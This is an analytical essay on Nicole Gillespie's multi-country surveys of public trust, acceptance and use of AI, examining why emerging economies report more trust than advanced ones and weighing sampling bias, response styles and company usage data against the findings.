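# Trust in and use of AI in emerging and advanced economies: Nicole Gillespie's survey findings

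## What the surveys measured and how large the gap is

Nicole Gillespie is a professor of management who holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School. Since 2020 she has led a series of surveys on public trust in artificial intelligence, funded by the professional services firm KPMG. The latest and largest covers 48,340 adults in 47 countries. People in emerging economies such as India, China, Brazil and South Africa reported trusting AI more, accepting it more readily and using it more often than people in advanced economies such as Germany, Japan and the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in the emerging economies are willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in the advanced ones. The survey uses the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts 17 of the 47 countries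 as emerging and 30 as advanced.

### Four surveys

The first survey in the series, in 2020, covered only Australia. The 2021 survey added Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IMF classifies all five countries as advanced economies, so neither survey could compare advanced economies with emerging ones.

The third survey began in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including the emerging economies of Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In the country profiles for *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) reported that 67% of people in China and 56% in Brazil were willing to trust AI, compared with 35% in Germany, 34% in Australia, 32% in Canada and 16% in Finland. Acceptance of AI was 95% in China and 87% in Brazil, compared with 55% in Australia.

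In 2022, people in all four emerging countries were on average more willing to rely on AI than people in any of the other 13 countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, India averaged 5.4, China 5.3, Brazil 5.0 and South Africa 4.7, while the highest average among the other countries was Singapore's 4.4. The online summary of the study, University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts "western countries" with the emerging economies, but Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel do not clearly fit either group.

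The researchers collected answers for the fourth survey between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 and published the results in April 2025. This appears to be the latest survey, as the business school's results page, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), still presented it in September 2026. The answers are therefore almost two years old, which is a long time for opinions about AI.

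### How the 2025 survey worked

Each national sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. The research company Dynata supplied the panels. The researchers matched each sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, with some exceptions, and graduates are overrepresented in many of the emerging economies. Even a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

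Gillespie and colleagues deliberately chose countries that covered every region of the world, had a range of scores on an index of responsible AI governance, and led in AI activity and readiness. They judged readiness mainly by a 2023 ranking of governments, choosing countries at or near the top for their region. The 17 emerging economies are therefore skewed towards countries where AI is already doing well, and the results may not hold for emerging economies in general. Each country's sample is about the same size, so Costa Rica counts for as much as India in the group figures. Weighting by population would probably raise the emerging average, because India and China are both far above it.

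People can mean different things by "AI", so the researchers first gave everyone a short definition adapted from the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four topics: AI systems in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, or AI that helps managers with hiring and promotion. Respondents read a description of their topic and answered the questions on trust and acceptance with it in mind. Random assignment gives every country roughly the same mix of topics, which makes the countries easier to compare. If the survey had asked only about "AI", people in one country might have pictured a chatbot and people in another a cancer scan, and the gap between countries could have come from that difference.

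Trust varied somewhat by use. Worldwide, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. The ten-point spread between the most and least trusted uses is smaller than the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

Professional translators put the questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and other translators turned it back into English as a check. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks, or failed one check and also did something like give the same answer down a whole list. They reported a difference between groups only if it was statistically significant at the 0.001 level and accounted for at least 3% of the variation in people's answers. With 48,000 respondents, the significance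 test alone would be nearly useless because trivial differences would pass it. The 3% rule is stricter, although by the usual benchmarks it falls between a small effect (1%) and a medium one (6%).

Gillespie and colleagues noticed a pattern in the answers and then adopted the IMF's division into emerging and advanced economies to describe it. Grouping countries after seeing the results normally deserves some suspicion, because with 47 countries one can nearly always find a line that separates high scores from low. This is less of a concern here because the 2022 survey had already found the same contrast with fewer countries, and the IMF created its classification for its own purposes.

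The division between emerging and advanced economies puts some very different countries in the same group. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, both wealthy oil exporters, count as emerging alongside Nigeria and India. Poland, Hungary and Romania also count as emerging, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and the Baltic states count as advanced. China is in the emerging group despite its size because its income per person is still well below that of the advanced economies.

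KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, and KPMG staff sat on its advisory group. The university team states that it ran the research independently. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject, and the report lists the firm's "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader" as a contact. That interest could plausibly have influenced the report's advice to companies on governing AI, but it seems less likely to have produced a difference between Nigeria and Finland.

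### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Three of the survey's measures sound alike and are easy to run together.

*Trust* means a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or giving it information, based on positive expectations of how it will behave. The researchers measured it with seven questions beginning "How willing are you to...". Some are about relying on an AI system's output, some are about sharing personal information so that the system can do its job, and one is directly about trusting AI systems. Answers range from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. The headline percentage counts everyone from "somewhat willing" upwards. Worldwide, 46% were willing, 19% were in the middle and 35% were unwilling.

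*Perceived trustworthiness* is a belief about the systems themselves, measured with nine statements about their technical ability (such as whether their output is accurate) and whether they are safe and ethical to use. Agreeing that a system is accurate involves no risk, but relying on it does, so people score higher on trustworthiness than on trust. Worldwide, 58% see AI systems as trustworthy. The two measures are still strongly correlated (0.79). People everywhere rate AI's ability more highly than its safety. In Egypt, 83% regard AI systems as accurate and helpful, and 72% regard them as safe and secure. In Finland, the shares are about a half and a third.

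Some press coverage reversed the 58% figure. The Cyprus Mail reported that 58% of respondents viewed the technology as untrustworthy, but in the report, 58% viewed it as trustworthy.

*Acceptance* is how far a person accepts or approves of AI use, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The headline figure of 72% worldwide includes everyone who answered "moderately" or above, which is a generous threshold. Only 33% chose "highly" or "completely", so more than half of those counted as accepting AI answered "moderately".

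A country can rank lower on trust in AI than on acceptance of it. Finland was the least trusting of the 17 countries in the 2022 survey, with 16% willing to trust AI, yet 63% of Finns accepted it, a higher share than in Australia or Canada. In the 2025 results, Finland again ranks last on trust, while Australia and New Zealand rank last on acceptance.

### The gap between the two groups

The emerging economies score higher on every one of these measures, and by similar amounts.

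| Measure (2025 report) | Answers that count | Emerging | Advanced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "Somewhat willing" and above | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | "Somewhat agree" and above | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Acceptance | "Moderately" and above | 84% | 65% | 19 |
| Optimism about AI | "Moderately" and above | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Excitement about AI | "Moderately" and above | 74% | 51% | 23 |
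| Worry about AI | "Moderately" and above | 56% | 64% | −8 |

Reported use differs by about as much. In the emerging economies, 80% of people say they intentionally use AI tools at least every few months, compared with 58% in the advanced economies.

The row on worry differs from the others. People in the emerging economies are much more optimistic about AI than people in the advanced economies but only somewhat less worried, and more than half of them do worry. In the advanced economies, worry and optimism are nearly equally common.

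The percentage of people counted as trusting AI depends on where the scale is cut. Gillespie and colleagues also publish an average trust score for each country, and the simple mean of those scores is about 4.5 out of 7 for the emerging economies and 3.8 for the advanced ones. The midpoint, 4, means "neither willing nor unwilling", so the typical answer is slightly on the willing side of neutral in an emerging economy and slightly on the unwilling side in an advanced one. This difference of roughly two thirds of a point becomes 18 percentage points because the two averages fall on either side of the cut. Both measures show a real gap, but it would be misleading to say that emerging economies trust AI and advanced economies do not, since 43% of people in the emerging economies are either undecided or unwilling to trust it.

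### The spread within each group

Nigeria has the highest trust in AI of the 47 countries, at 79%. India, Egypt, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are all above 60%. In Nigeria and these five countries, at least 49% of people report high acceptance. Poland has the lowest trust of the emerging economies, at 41%, which is about the average for advanced economies. Fewer than half of respondents also trust AI in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Romania.

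The advanced economies vary almost as much. More than half of people trust AI in Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore, compared with 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. Norway's average score of 4.4 is higher than that of seven of the 17 emerging economies, so the two groups overlap now that the survey covers 30 more countries than in 2022, when they were clearly separate.

Sorting the emerging economies by region makes the pattern easier to read. These are simple averages of the country scores for trust.

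| Countries | Average trust score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Eight emerging economies in Asia, Africa and the Middle East (China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, UAE) | 4.85 |
| Six in Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico) | 4.18 |
| Three in eastern Europe (Hungary, Poland, Romania) | 4.00 |
| All 30 advanced economies | 3.83 |

Most of the gap comes from the eight countries in the top row, which are a full point above the advanced average. The Latin American countries are about a third of a point above it, and the three eastern European ones are barely above it. A country's level of economic development alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the UAE is far richer than Colombia but its people trust AI far more.

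### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The headline figures in the last two reports are not comparable, so they do not show whether trust has risen. The share of people undecided or unwilling to trust AI was 61% in the 2023 report and 54% in the 2025 report, but the later survey added 30 countries and changed the list of AI uses, dropping public safety and consumer recommendations and adding generative AI. In Finland, the share willing to trust AI rose from 16% to 25% between the two reports, even though the average on the reliance questions used in both surveys stayed at 3.4.

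To compare the two surveys, the researchers used only the questions, the 17 countries and the three AI uses that both covered. Across these countries and uses, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who see it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Different people answered each survey, so these are population trends and cannot show how any individual's views changed.

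Gillespie and colleagues do not split this comparison by economic group, except to note that they found no clear difference between the groups in how attitudes changed. The figures below come from their scores for 17 countries, four emerging and 13 advanced, and give each country equal weight. The published scores have one decimal place, so the second decimal here is approximate.

| Measure | Group | 2022 | 2024 |
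|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI (1 to 7) | Four emerging | 5.10 | 4.78 |
| | 13 advanced | 4.04 | 3.73 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Four emerging | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| | 13 advanced | 4.62 | 4.38 |
| Worry about AI (1 to 5) | Four emerging | 2.60 | 2.83 |
| | 13 advanced | 2.63 | 2.99 |

Willingness to rely on AI fell by about three tenths of a point in both groups as ChatGPT arrived and adoption grew quickly over two years, so the gap between them stayed at just over one point. This gap is larger than the one across all 47 countries because China and India, which both rank near the top, make up half of this small emerging group.

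The changes varied widely between countries. Brazil's score fell from 5.0 to 4.4, nearly half of the combined fall among the four emerging economies, while South Africa's fell only from 4.7 to 4.6. Among the advanced economies, scores fell by 0.7 in Japan and 0.6 in Germany but did not change in South Korea or Finland. The 2022 scores may have been something of a peak, at least in the west, since trust in AI rose between 2020 and 2022 in all five countries of the earlier study, and willingness to rely on AI had fallen in all five by 2024.

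The researchers suspect that people who used AI more learned its limits and relied on it more carefully. That could well explain changes over time, but it doesn't explain differences between countries, because people in the countries that use AI most also trust it most.

In 2022, people in emerging and advanced economies were equally worried about AI, although their willingness to rely on it already differed by a full point, so the gap in trust cannot simply reflect a gap in worry. Worry then rose in both groups, more so in the advanced economies, and China was the only one of the 17 countries where average worry fell. The largest rise was in Brazil, from 49% of people in 2022 to 75% in 2024, yet 53% of Brazilians were still willing to rely on AI.

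## Why people in emerging economies report more trust

Gillespie and colleagues suggest several reasons why people in emerging economies report more trust in AI. AI may bring greater benefits where services are scarce and matter more to economies that are still developing. People in these economies also say they know more about AI, and they have a better opinion of the laws that govern it and the companies behind it. The survey supports some of these explanations better than others.

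| What people report (2025 report) | Emerging | Advanced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect benefits from AI | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Have experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| Have some training or education in AI | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Have moderate or high knowledge of AI | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| Can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% | 23 |
| See current safeguards as adequate | 55% | 37% | 18 |
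| Have confidence in big technology companies | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Have confidence in commercial organisations | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Have confidence in their government | 65% | 58% | 7 |

The last three rows count people with at least moderate confidence that these bodies will develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

### Benefits and development

Healthcare is the report's main example of a greater relative benefit, since AI that helps with diagnosis adds more where there are few doctors. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that AI could help people overcome gaps in language, skills and contacts that keep them out of better jobs or foreign markets. Respondents in emerging and advanced economies differ most on whether AI has increased fairness (66% and 43%), enhanced creativity (80% and 59%) and improved outcomes for people (84% and 64%).

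The figures for experienced benefits come only from people who had some experience of the AI use they were assigned. For healthcare AI, that was 28% of people in the emerging economies and 13% in the advanced ones. Averaged across the four topics, it was a little under half of the emerging sample and about a third of the advanced sample. Most people in emerging economies have not knowingly come across AI in healthcare, so their own experience of it cannot explain much of their trust, although their hopes for it might.

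Differences in income also fit the scarcity argument badly. Across the whole survey, people who place themselves in a high income group are twice as likely to trust AI as people in a low one, and they report more benefits from it (80% compared with 60%). If people trusted AI because it fills gaps in services, we would expect the poor to trust it most. A possible explanation, narrower than the report's, is that AI mainly helps people who already have a good phone, some education and a job in which it is useful, and that such people have more to gain from it in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

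The survey has no question about AI's role in national development. To support this explanation, Gillespie and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index and two reports from Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer. Their own data also offer some indirect support. In most of the emerging economies, more than 90% of people want to learn more about AI, compared with 59% to 67% in seven advanced economies, including Australia, Japan and the United States.

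Observers who have worked in or visited emerging economies describe something similar. In *Emerging economies optimistically embracing AI*, the economist Spence (2025) wrote that almost everyone he met on a trip to Kazakhstan expected AI to help solve the country's problems, but the people he lists are academics, policymakers and entrepreneurs, who are not typical of the population. An essay published by the research centre of Translated, a translation company, draws on two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms. It describes people there as "rational optimists" who see AI as a new tool against corruption, poverty and joblessness. These accounts make the explanation more believable, but they don't show how much of the gap in trust it explains.

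### Literacy

People in emerging economies report more AI training, knowledge and skill than people in advanced economies. The survey also included a small test, asking whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition rely on AI. People in emerging economies were right more often (70% vs. 61%). The gap in self-reported knowledge is twice as large, so some of it may reflect greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

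Changes over time give little sign that greater literacy produces trust. Between 2022 and 2024, average self-rated knowledge of AI rose from 2.1 to 2.8 out of 5 in Estonia and from 2.5 to 3.0 in Brazil, the largest increases among the 17 countries in both surveys. Yet willingness to rely on AI fell slightly in Estonia and sharply in Brazil. Experience with AI doesn't guarantee optimism either. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern overall in a 2026 Gallup survey of 37 countries. But according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

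### How the model weighs the explanations

Gillespie and colleagues compared the explanations with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once and allows for error in how the survey questions measure each attitude. The model has four drivers: AI literacy, expected benefits, perceived risks, and institutional drivers (the belief that safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI). Each driver can affect acceptance of AI directly or through trust, which here combines willingness to trust AI and the belief that it is trustworthy.

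The coefficients are standardised so that they can be compared. The coefficient from trust to acceptance is .43, so a person one standard deviation higher on trust should be about .43 standard deviations higher on acceptance, if the other predictors are equal. A driver's total effect on acceptance is its effect on trust multiplied by .43, plus its direct effect. For the institutional drivers, this is .62 × .43 + .17, or about .44.

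| Driver | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional drivers | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

The institutional drivers have almost three times the effect of expected benefits on trust, but their lead is much smaller for acceptance.

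In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Gillespie said that higher trust and adoption in emerging economies were probably due to greater relative benefits and the growing role of AI in economic development. She did not mention safeguards or confidence in companies, which matter most in her own model, with benefits a distant second. Both explanations could be right, since people who see AI as a route to prosperity may also view the companies that make it and the governments that promote it more favorably. The model does not test that idea.

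### Where the countries differ

The model pools people from all 47 countries, so its coefficients show how trusting people differ from wary ones in general, but don't directly explain why trust differs between countries such as Nigeria and Germany. The report's country scores allow a rough check. The table below shows simple averages of those scores, with the six emerging economies that trust AI most in the first row.

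| Countries | Trust (1 to 7) | Expected benefits (1 to 5) | Ability to use AI (1 to 7) | Adequacy of safeguards (1 to 7) | Perceived risks (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, UAE | 4.97 | 3.88 | 5.40 | 5.17 | 3.25 |
| Six Latin American countries | 4.18 | 3.90 | 5.32 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| 30 advanced economies | 3.83 | 3.31 | 4.33 | 3.80 | 3.45 |

Latin Americans expect as much benefit from AI as people in the six high-trust countries and feel almost as able to use it, but their trust is much closer to the level in the advanced economies. They worry more about the risks, fewer of them have had training (49% compared with 65%), and above all, they rate the safeguards a full point lower. Expected benefits may well help explain why Latin Americans trust AI a little more than Europeans do, but not why Indians trust it so much more than Colombians do.

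### Whether the model shows causes

Once the model includes the drivers and trust, living in an emerging economy has almost no direct effect on acceptance (a coefficient of .03 at most). A Nigerian and a German who gave the same answers about benefits, risks, literacy, institutions and trust would probably accept AI to about the same degree. This result may not settle why the two groups of countries differ.

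But the model does not explain why Nigerians and Germans give such different answers. Politics, culture, economic prospects or habits of answering surveys could have shaped all of their answers. The published model also links emerging-economy status only to acceptance, so it does not show how much of the gap in trust would remain after accounting for the drivers.

Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, because each person answered all the questions at one time. Believing that safeguards are adequate could make someone trust AI, but someone who already trusts AI may also assume that the safeguards are adequate. The report nonetheless says that drivers "influence" trust, and its advice to governments assumes that better safeguards would raise trust.

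It is also unclear whether trusting AI and believing that its safeguards are adequate are distinct attitudes. The survey measured the adequacy of safeguards with four statements, one of which says that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Agreeing with that is close to saying that one trusts AI. The correlation between trust and the full four-statement measure is .67. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is remarkably high for a survey of attitudes. The figure is that high partly because it is corrected for measurement error, and probably also because the survey asks people nearly the same thing twice.

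Many people also judge the safeguards without knowing of any. In each of the six high-trust countries, between 67% and 73% of people see current safeguards as adequate, but in none of them does a majority know of any law, regulation or policy that applies to AI. The highest share is 49%, in China. The European Union's AI Act had entered into force before the survey, though few of its obligations applied yet. People living under it rated their safeguards no higher than people in other advanced economies did. People seem to base their ratings on a general confidence that someone is in charge.

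If opinions of safeguards strongly affected trust, the two should also tend to change together. Across the 17 countries in both surveys, changes in opinions of safeguards and in willingness to rely on AI have a correlation of only about .3, which could easily be chance with so few countries. Willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan, even though people there thought slightly better of their safeguards in 2024. This is a crude test that uses rounded averages and leaves out confidence in companies, but an effect as large as the one in the model should have produced a stronger correlation.

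### Whether the trust is "blind optimism"

Gillespie and colleagues argue that people in emerging economies see and experience the harms of AI much as others do, but that greater benefits offset them. They reject the explanation that trust is high because people haven't noticed the dangers. Concern about the risks is almost identical, at 78% in the emerging economies and 79% in the advanced ones. Among people with experience of the AI use they were asked about, 46% in emerging economies and 40% in advanced ones report experiencing or observing negative outcomes. The difference is larger for job loss, at 46% and 34%. In China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, job loss is the greatest concern or tied for greatest, while in almost every other country people worry most about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact.

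In a later 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, people were pessimistic about AI's effects on employment and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

However, average concern is equal in emerging and advanced economies partly because averaging hides differences between countries. Latin Americans are more concerned than people in the advanced economies, and people in the six high-trust countries are somewhat less concerned. China has the lowest share of concerned people of all 47 countries, but that share is still 67%, so trust there isn't blind. Still, the claim of equal concern holds least well in the countries where trust is highest.

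Awareness of risk is also a weak test of whether trust is justified. In the model, concern about risks barely lowers trust, so people can be well aware of the dangers and rely on AI anyway. Finding out whether people trust AI too much would require comparing their trust with how well the systems work in their own languages and for their own tasks, which the survey did not do.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that high trust can lead to overconfidence and complacency. Worldwide, 66% of employees who use AI say they have relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% say they have made mistakes at work because of it. People who use AI more often are also more likely to use it carelessly, and regular use at work is more common in emerging economies (72%) than in advanced ones (49%). *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared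 optimism about AI products with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and legal frameworks. Emerging and developing economies were more optimistic but less prepared. The index is too broad to show that their laws in particular are weaker, but it doesn't support the idea that people there feel safer because their countries are better equipped.

### Rival explanations

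Perhaps people who trust their institutions in general extend that trust to AI. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes cross-national work in which people with little confidence in national institutions also tended to be sceptical of AI, and a study in Taiwan that found a similar pattern for trust in government and business. But the institutional drivers in Gillespie's model concern AI specifically, as *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out. Danes have high trust in their public institutions, yet their average trust in AI is 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in Romania, where at least half of people lack confidence in their government's use of AI. General trust may help to explain differences between people within a country, but it would poorly predict how these two countries compare.

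*Conditional Values* (2026) cites research by Molina and Sundar showing that people who distrust other humans sometimes trust AI more. Someone who expects an official to ask for a bribe might reasonably prefer a machine. That would fit the large gap between emerging and advanced economies in the share of people who say AI has increased fairness, though the survey did not ask them what they were comparing AI with.

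Recent economic growth is another possible explanation. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived may expect the same from the next technology. This explanation fits China and India well but other countries poorly. Poland and Romania have grown quickly since the 1990s and have fairly low trust in AI, while Nigeria has the highest trust even though its income per person has fallen since the mid-2010s.

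Media coverage could matter too. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, exposure to science news can improve people's view of AI, while negative or exaggerated portrayals can increase their concern. Gillespie's model has no measure of what people read or watch. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share a good deal of English-language media and are among the countries where the fewest people expect benefits from AI. But expectations are also among the lowest in Finland and Japan, and English-language media also reach many people in Nigeria and India.

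Finally, some respondents may not have felt free to say what they think. The governments of China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE punish public criticism, and the survey asks whether the law is adequate and whether the government will use AI in the public interest. Some respondents there probably gave the safe answer, which would inflate the scores for laws and government most. But Indians and Nigerians can criticise their governments far more openly, and they trust AI more than people in any of those four countries do and rate their safeguards at least as highly.

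## Whether the gap holds in other samples and measures

Other surveys broadly agree that people in emerging economies view AI more favourably than people in advanced economies, although the pattern depends on the question. The evidence for a similar gap in use is much weaker. Data from technology companies suggest that rich countries use AI more per person, the opposite of what Gillespie and colleagues' respondents reported. The most likely reason for this discrepancy is that online panels in poorer countries reach people who are unrepresentative of the population.

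### Who answered the survey

In India, 87% of the sample had a university degree, whereas fewer than one in five Indian adults has one. Graduates made up 82% of the samples in Egypt and the UAE, 78% in Nigeria, 76% in China and 74% in Saudi Arabia. These six countries have the highest trust in the emerging group and also the most educated samples. In Hungary and Poland, where trust is much lower, graduates made up 31% and 45% of the samples.

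| Samples (simple averages) | University degree | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, UAE | 80% | 4.97 |
| The other 11 emerging economies | 47% | 4.19 |
| 30 advanced economies | 47% | 3.83 |

The share of graduates in a country's sample correlates with its average trust score at about .85 across the 17 emerging economies and about .4 across the 30 advanced ones. A few countries don't fit this pattern. Only 46% of South Africa's sample were graduates, yet its average trust equals Saudi Arabia's. South Korea's sample had 73%, more than any other advanced economy, but its average trust is middling.

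The larger share of graduates in the emerging-economy samples could explain only a small part of the gap, though. Across the whole survey, 52% of graduates trust AI, compared with 39% of everyone else. Graduates make up 59% of the average emerging-economy sample and 47% of the average advanced-economy one. That 12-point difference, multiplied by the 13-point difference in trust, accounts for less than two points of the 18-point gap. Gillespie and colleagues ran a more careful check, a multivariate analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for other characteristics. They report that the pattern did not change after adjusting for age and education, but they don't give the adjusted figures.

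This kind of adjustment works only if the sample includes enough people from each group. Only 13% of the Indian respondents, or about 130 people, had no degree. Most Indian adults have no more than lower secondary schooling, but only about ten respondents were in that group. Those ten had also joined an online panel, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most people with as little schooling.

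The check also left out income, which matters more for trust than education does. Among people who place themselves in a high income group, 69% trust AI, compared with 45% in the middle group and 32% in the low one. But income differences between the samples could not explain the whole gap, because only 13% of all respondents chose the high group and 15% the low one. Even if every high-income respondent lived in an emerging economy and every low-income respondent in an advanced one, those trust rates would produce a gap of only about 12 points.

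Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than their countries' populations, and Gillespie and colleagues note that online samples in emerging economies are commonly more affluent. A degree, money, city life and a willingness to fill in questionnaires online probably go together. That may be why the share of graduates correlates with trust much more strongly than the effect of a degree can explain. It is also possible that people in the six countries trust AI for reasons unrelated to sampling.

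The samples in the other 11 emerging economies have the same share of graduates as those in the advanced economies. Trust in these 11 is still about a third of a point higher than in the advanced economies, which is a little over half of the full gap. The sampling may well inflate the gap, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

### Habits of answering

People in some countries are more likely than others to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is one kind of response style. If people in emerging economies simply agreed more, they would also report more concern about the risks of AI and agree more often that it needs regulation. But concern is almost equal in the two groups, and people in emerging economies don't agree more often that regulation is needed. People in India, one of the most trusting countries, are the least likely of all to agree that it is.

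A general habit of saying yes therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. If people in emerging economies are less concerned about the risks but also say yes more readily to any question, the two differences could cancel out and concern would look equal. The comparison also does not detect a habit of giving pleasant answers. Someone who wants to please the researcher might overstate their trust, optimism and confidence in companies without claiming to be more worried.

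A tendency to agree can distort some of the measures more than others. All four statements about safeguards are worded positively, so people with this tendency will seem to rate the safeguards highly. Similarly, the right answer to every question in the small knowledge test was yes, so the higher score in emerging economies is poor evidence of greater knowledge.

The survey's attention checks catch careless answers but not a mild tendency to agree with statements. A better test would mix statements worded in opposite directions, or ask everyone to rate the same imaginary person's trust in AI to see whether people in different countries use the scale differently.

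### Use of AI

The figures for regular use (80% in the emerging economies and 58% in the advanced ones) cover personal, work and study purposes but leave out AI that runs in the background of things like email filters. They include people who use AI only every few months. Worldwide, 66% of people are regular users by this definition, but only 38% use AI weekly or daily.

The gap between emerging and advanced economies does not depend on that definition. Gillespie and colleagues report the full range of answers about use at work, and the two groups of countries differ most at the ends of that range.

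| How often employees use AI at work | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Most days or several times a day | 24% | 12% |
| Every week | 18% | 12% |
| Every month | 14% | 11% |
| Every few months | 16% | 14% |
| A few times a year | 13% | 16% |
| Never | 15% | 35% |

The first four rows add up to 72% and 49%. Weekly or daily use is 42% and 24%, so this stricter definition makes the gap slightly smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion.

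The national figures are hard to believe as descriptions of whole populations. India and Nigeria had the highest regular use, at 92%, compared with 53% in the United States and 43% in the Netherlands, the lowest. A large share of Nigerians do not use the internet at all, so the 92% can only describe the kind of Nigerian who answers online surveys. The same must be true, to a lesser degree, in India and Egypt.

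The earlier survey raises another doubt. In late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 89% of employees in both India and China said they used AI at work at least occasionally. Some no doubt did, but few office workers anywhere had a general-purpose AI tool at that time, so respondents may have counted a good deal of ordinary software as AI.

Advanced economies have also been catching up. In the 17 countries covered by both surveys, the average share of employees who used AI at work at all rose from 45% to 60% in the 13 advanced economies, and from 82% to 90% in the four emerging ones. The gap shrank from about 37 points to 30 in two years, partly because use in India and China had little room to grow. It may have narrowed further since.

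Gillespie and colleagues write that many emerging economies are "leading the way" in adopting AI, but they acknowledge in an endnote that identifying the leading countries would require a method other than a survey of public attitudes, and that their conclusions are not based on objective indicators of adoption or investment. They add that employees in emerging economies may report more AI in their organisations partly because their training helps them recognise it.

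Companies that supply AI can measure use more directly than surveys can, and their data show the opposite gap, with higher use in advanced economies. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI from activity on devices running its software, adjusted for differences in device ownership and internet access. It estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the "global north" and 14% in the "global south" used generative AI in the second half of 2025. A September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index compared each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's about a fifth.

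Both sources have biases. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Claude's users are not typical of AI users elsewhere. Microsoft's data cover computers better than phones, so they probably underestimate use in countries where most people go online by phone. But these biases would have to be very large to turn a deficit as big as India's into a lead. The pattern also has exceptions. The UAE, an emerging economy, came first in Microsoft's ranking at about 64%, while the United States was at only about 28%.

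People's own answers in Gallup's 2026 survey offer some support, since the "Worried West" that Gault described has many daily AI users. One would not expect that from the 2025 survey.

The survey and the company data may each be roughly right about different people. An educated professional in Lagos or Mumbai may well use AI more than a similar person in Amsterdam, while Nigerians and Indians as a whole use it much less than the Dutch. The gap in use is therefore unconfirmed for whole populations and is probably reversed.

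### Attitudes in other surveys

Surveys by the Pew Research Center are a better test of the gap in attitudes because Pew normally draws probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. In most countries it interviews people by phone or face to face, so it reaches many people whom an online panel misses. In middle-income countries, Pew Research Center (2025) compared people who had at most a lower secondary education with people who had more. Gillespie's Indian sample could not support that comparison well, because only 1% of its respondents are in the less educated group.

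In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 16% in South Korea and, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported, 19% in India. India, Australia and the United States fit the division between emerging and advanced economies, but Brazil and South Korea do not. Brazil's result does match the high level of worry that Gillespie found there.

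Pew Research Center found that no more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited about AI, so low concern does not always mean enthusiasm. It also found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, so some people in poorer ones may be unconcerned because they know little about it. In Gillespie's survey, people in emerging economies said they knew more than people in advanced economies did. The two surveys asked different questions, but the contrast is another sign that her panels in emerging economies are unusual.

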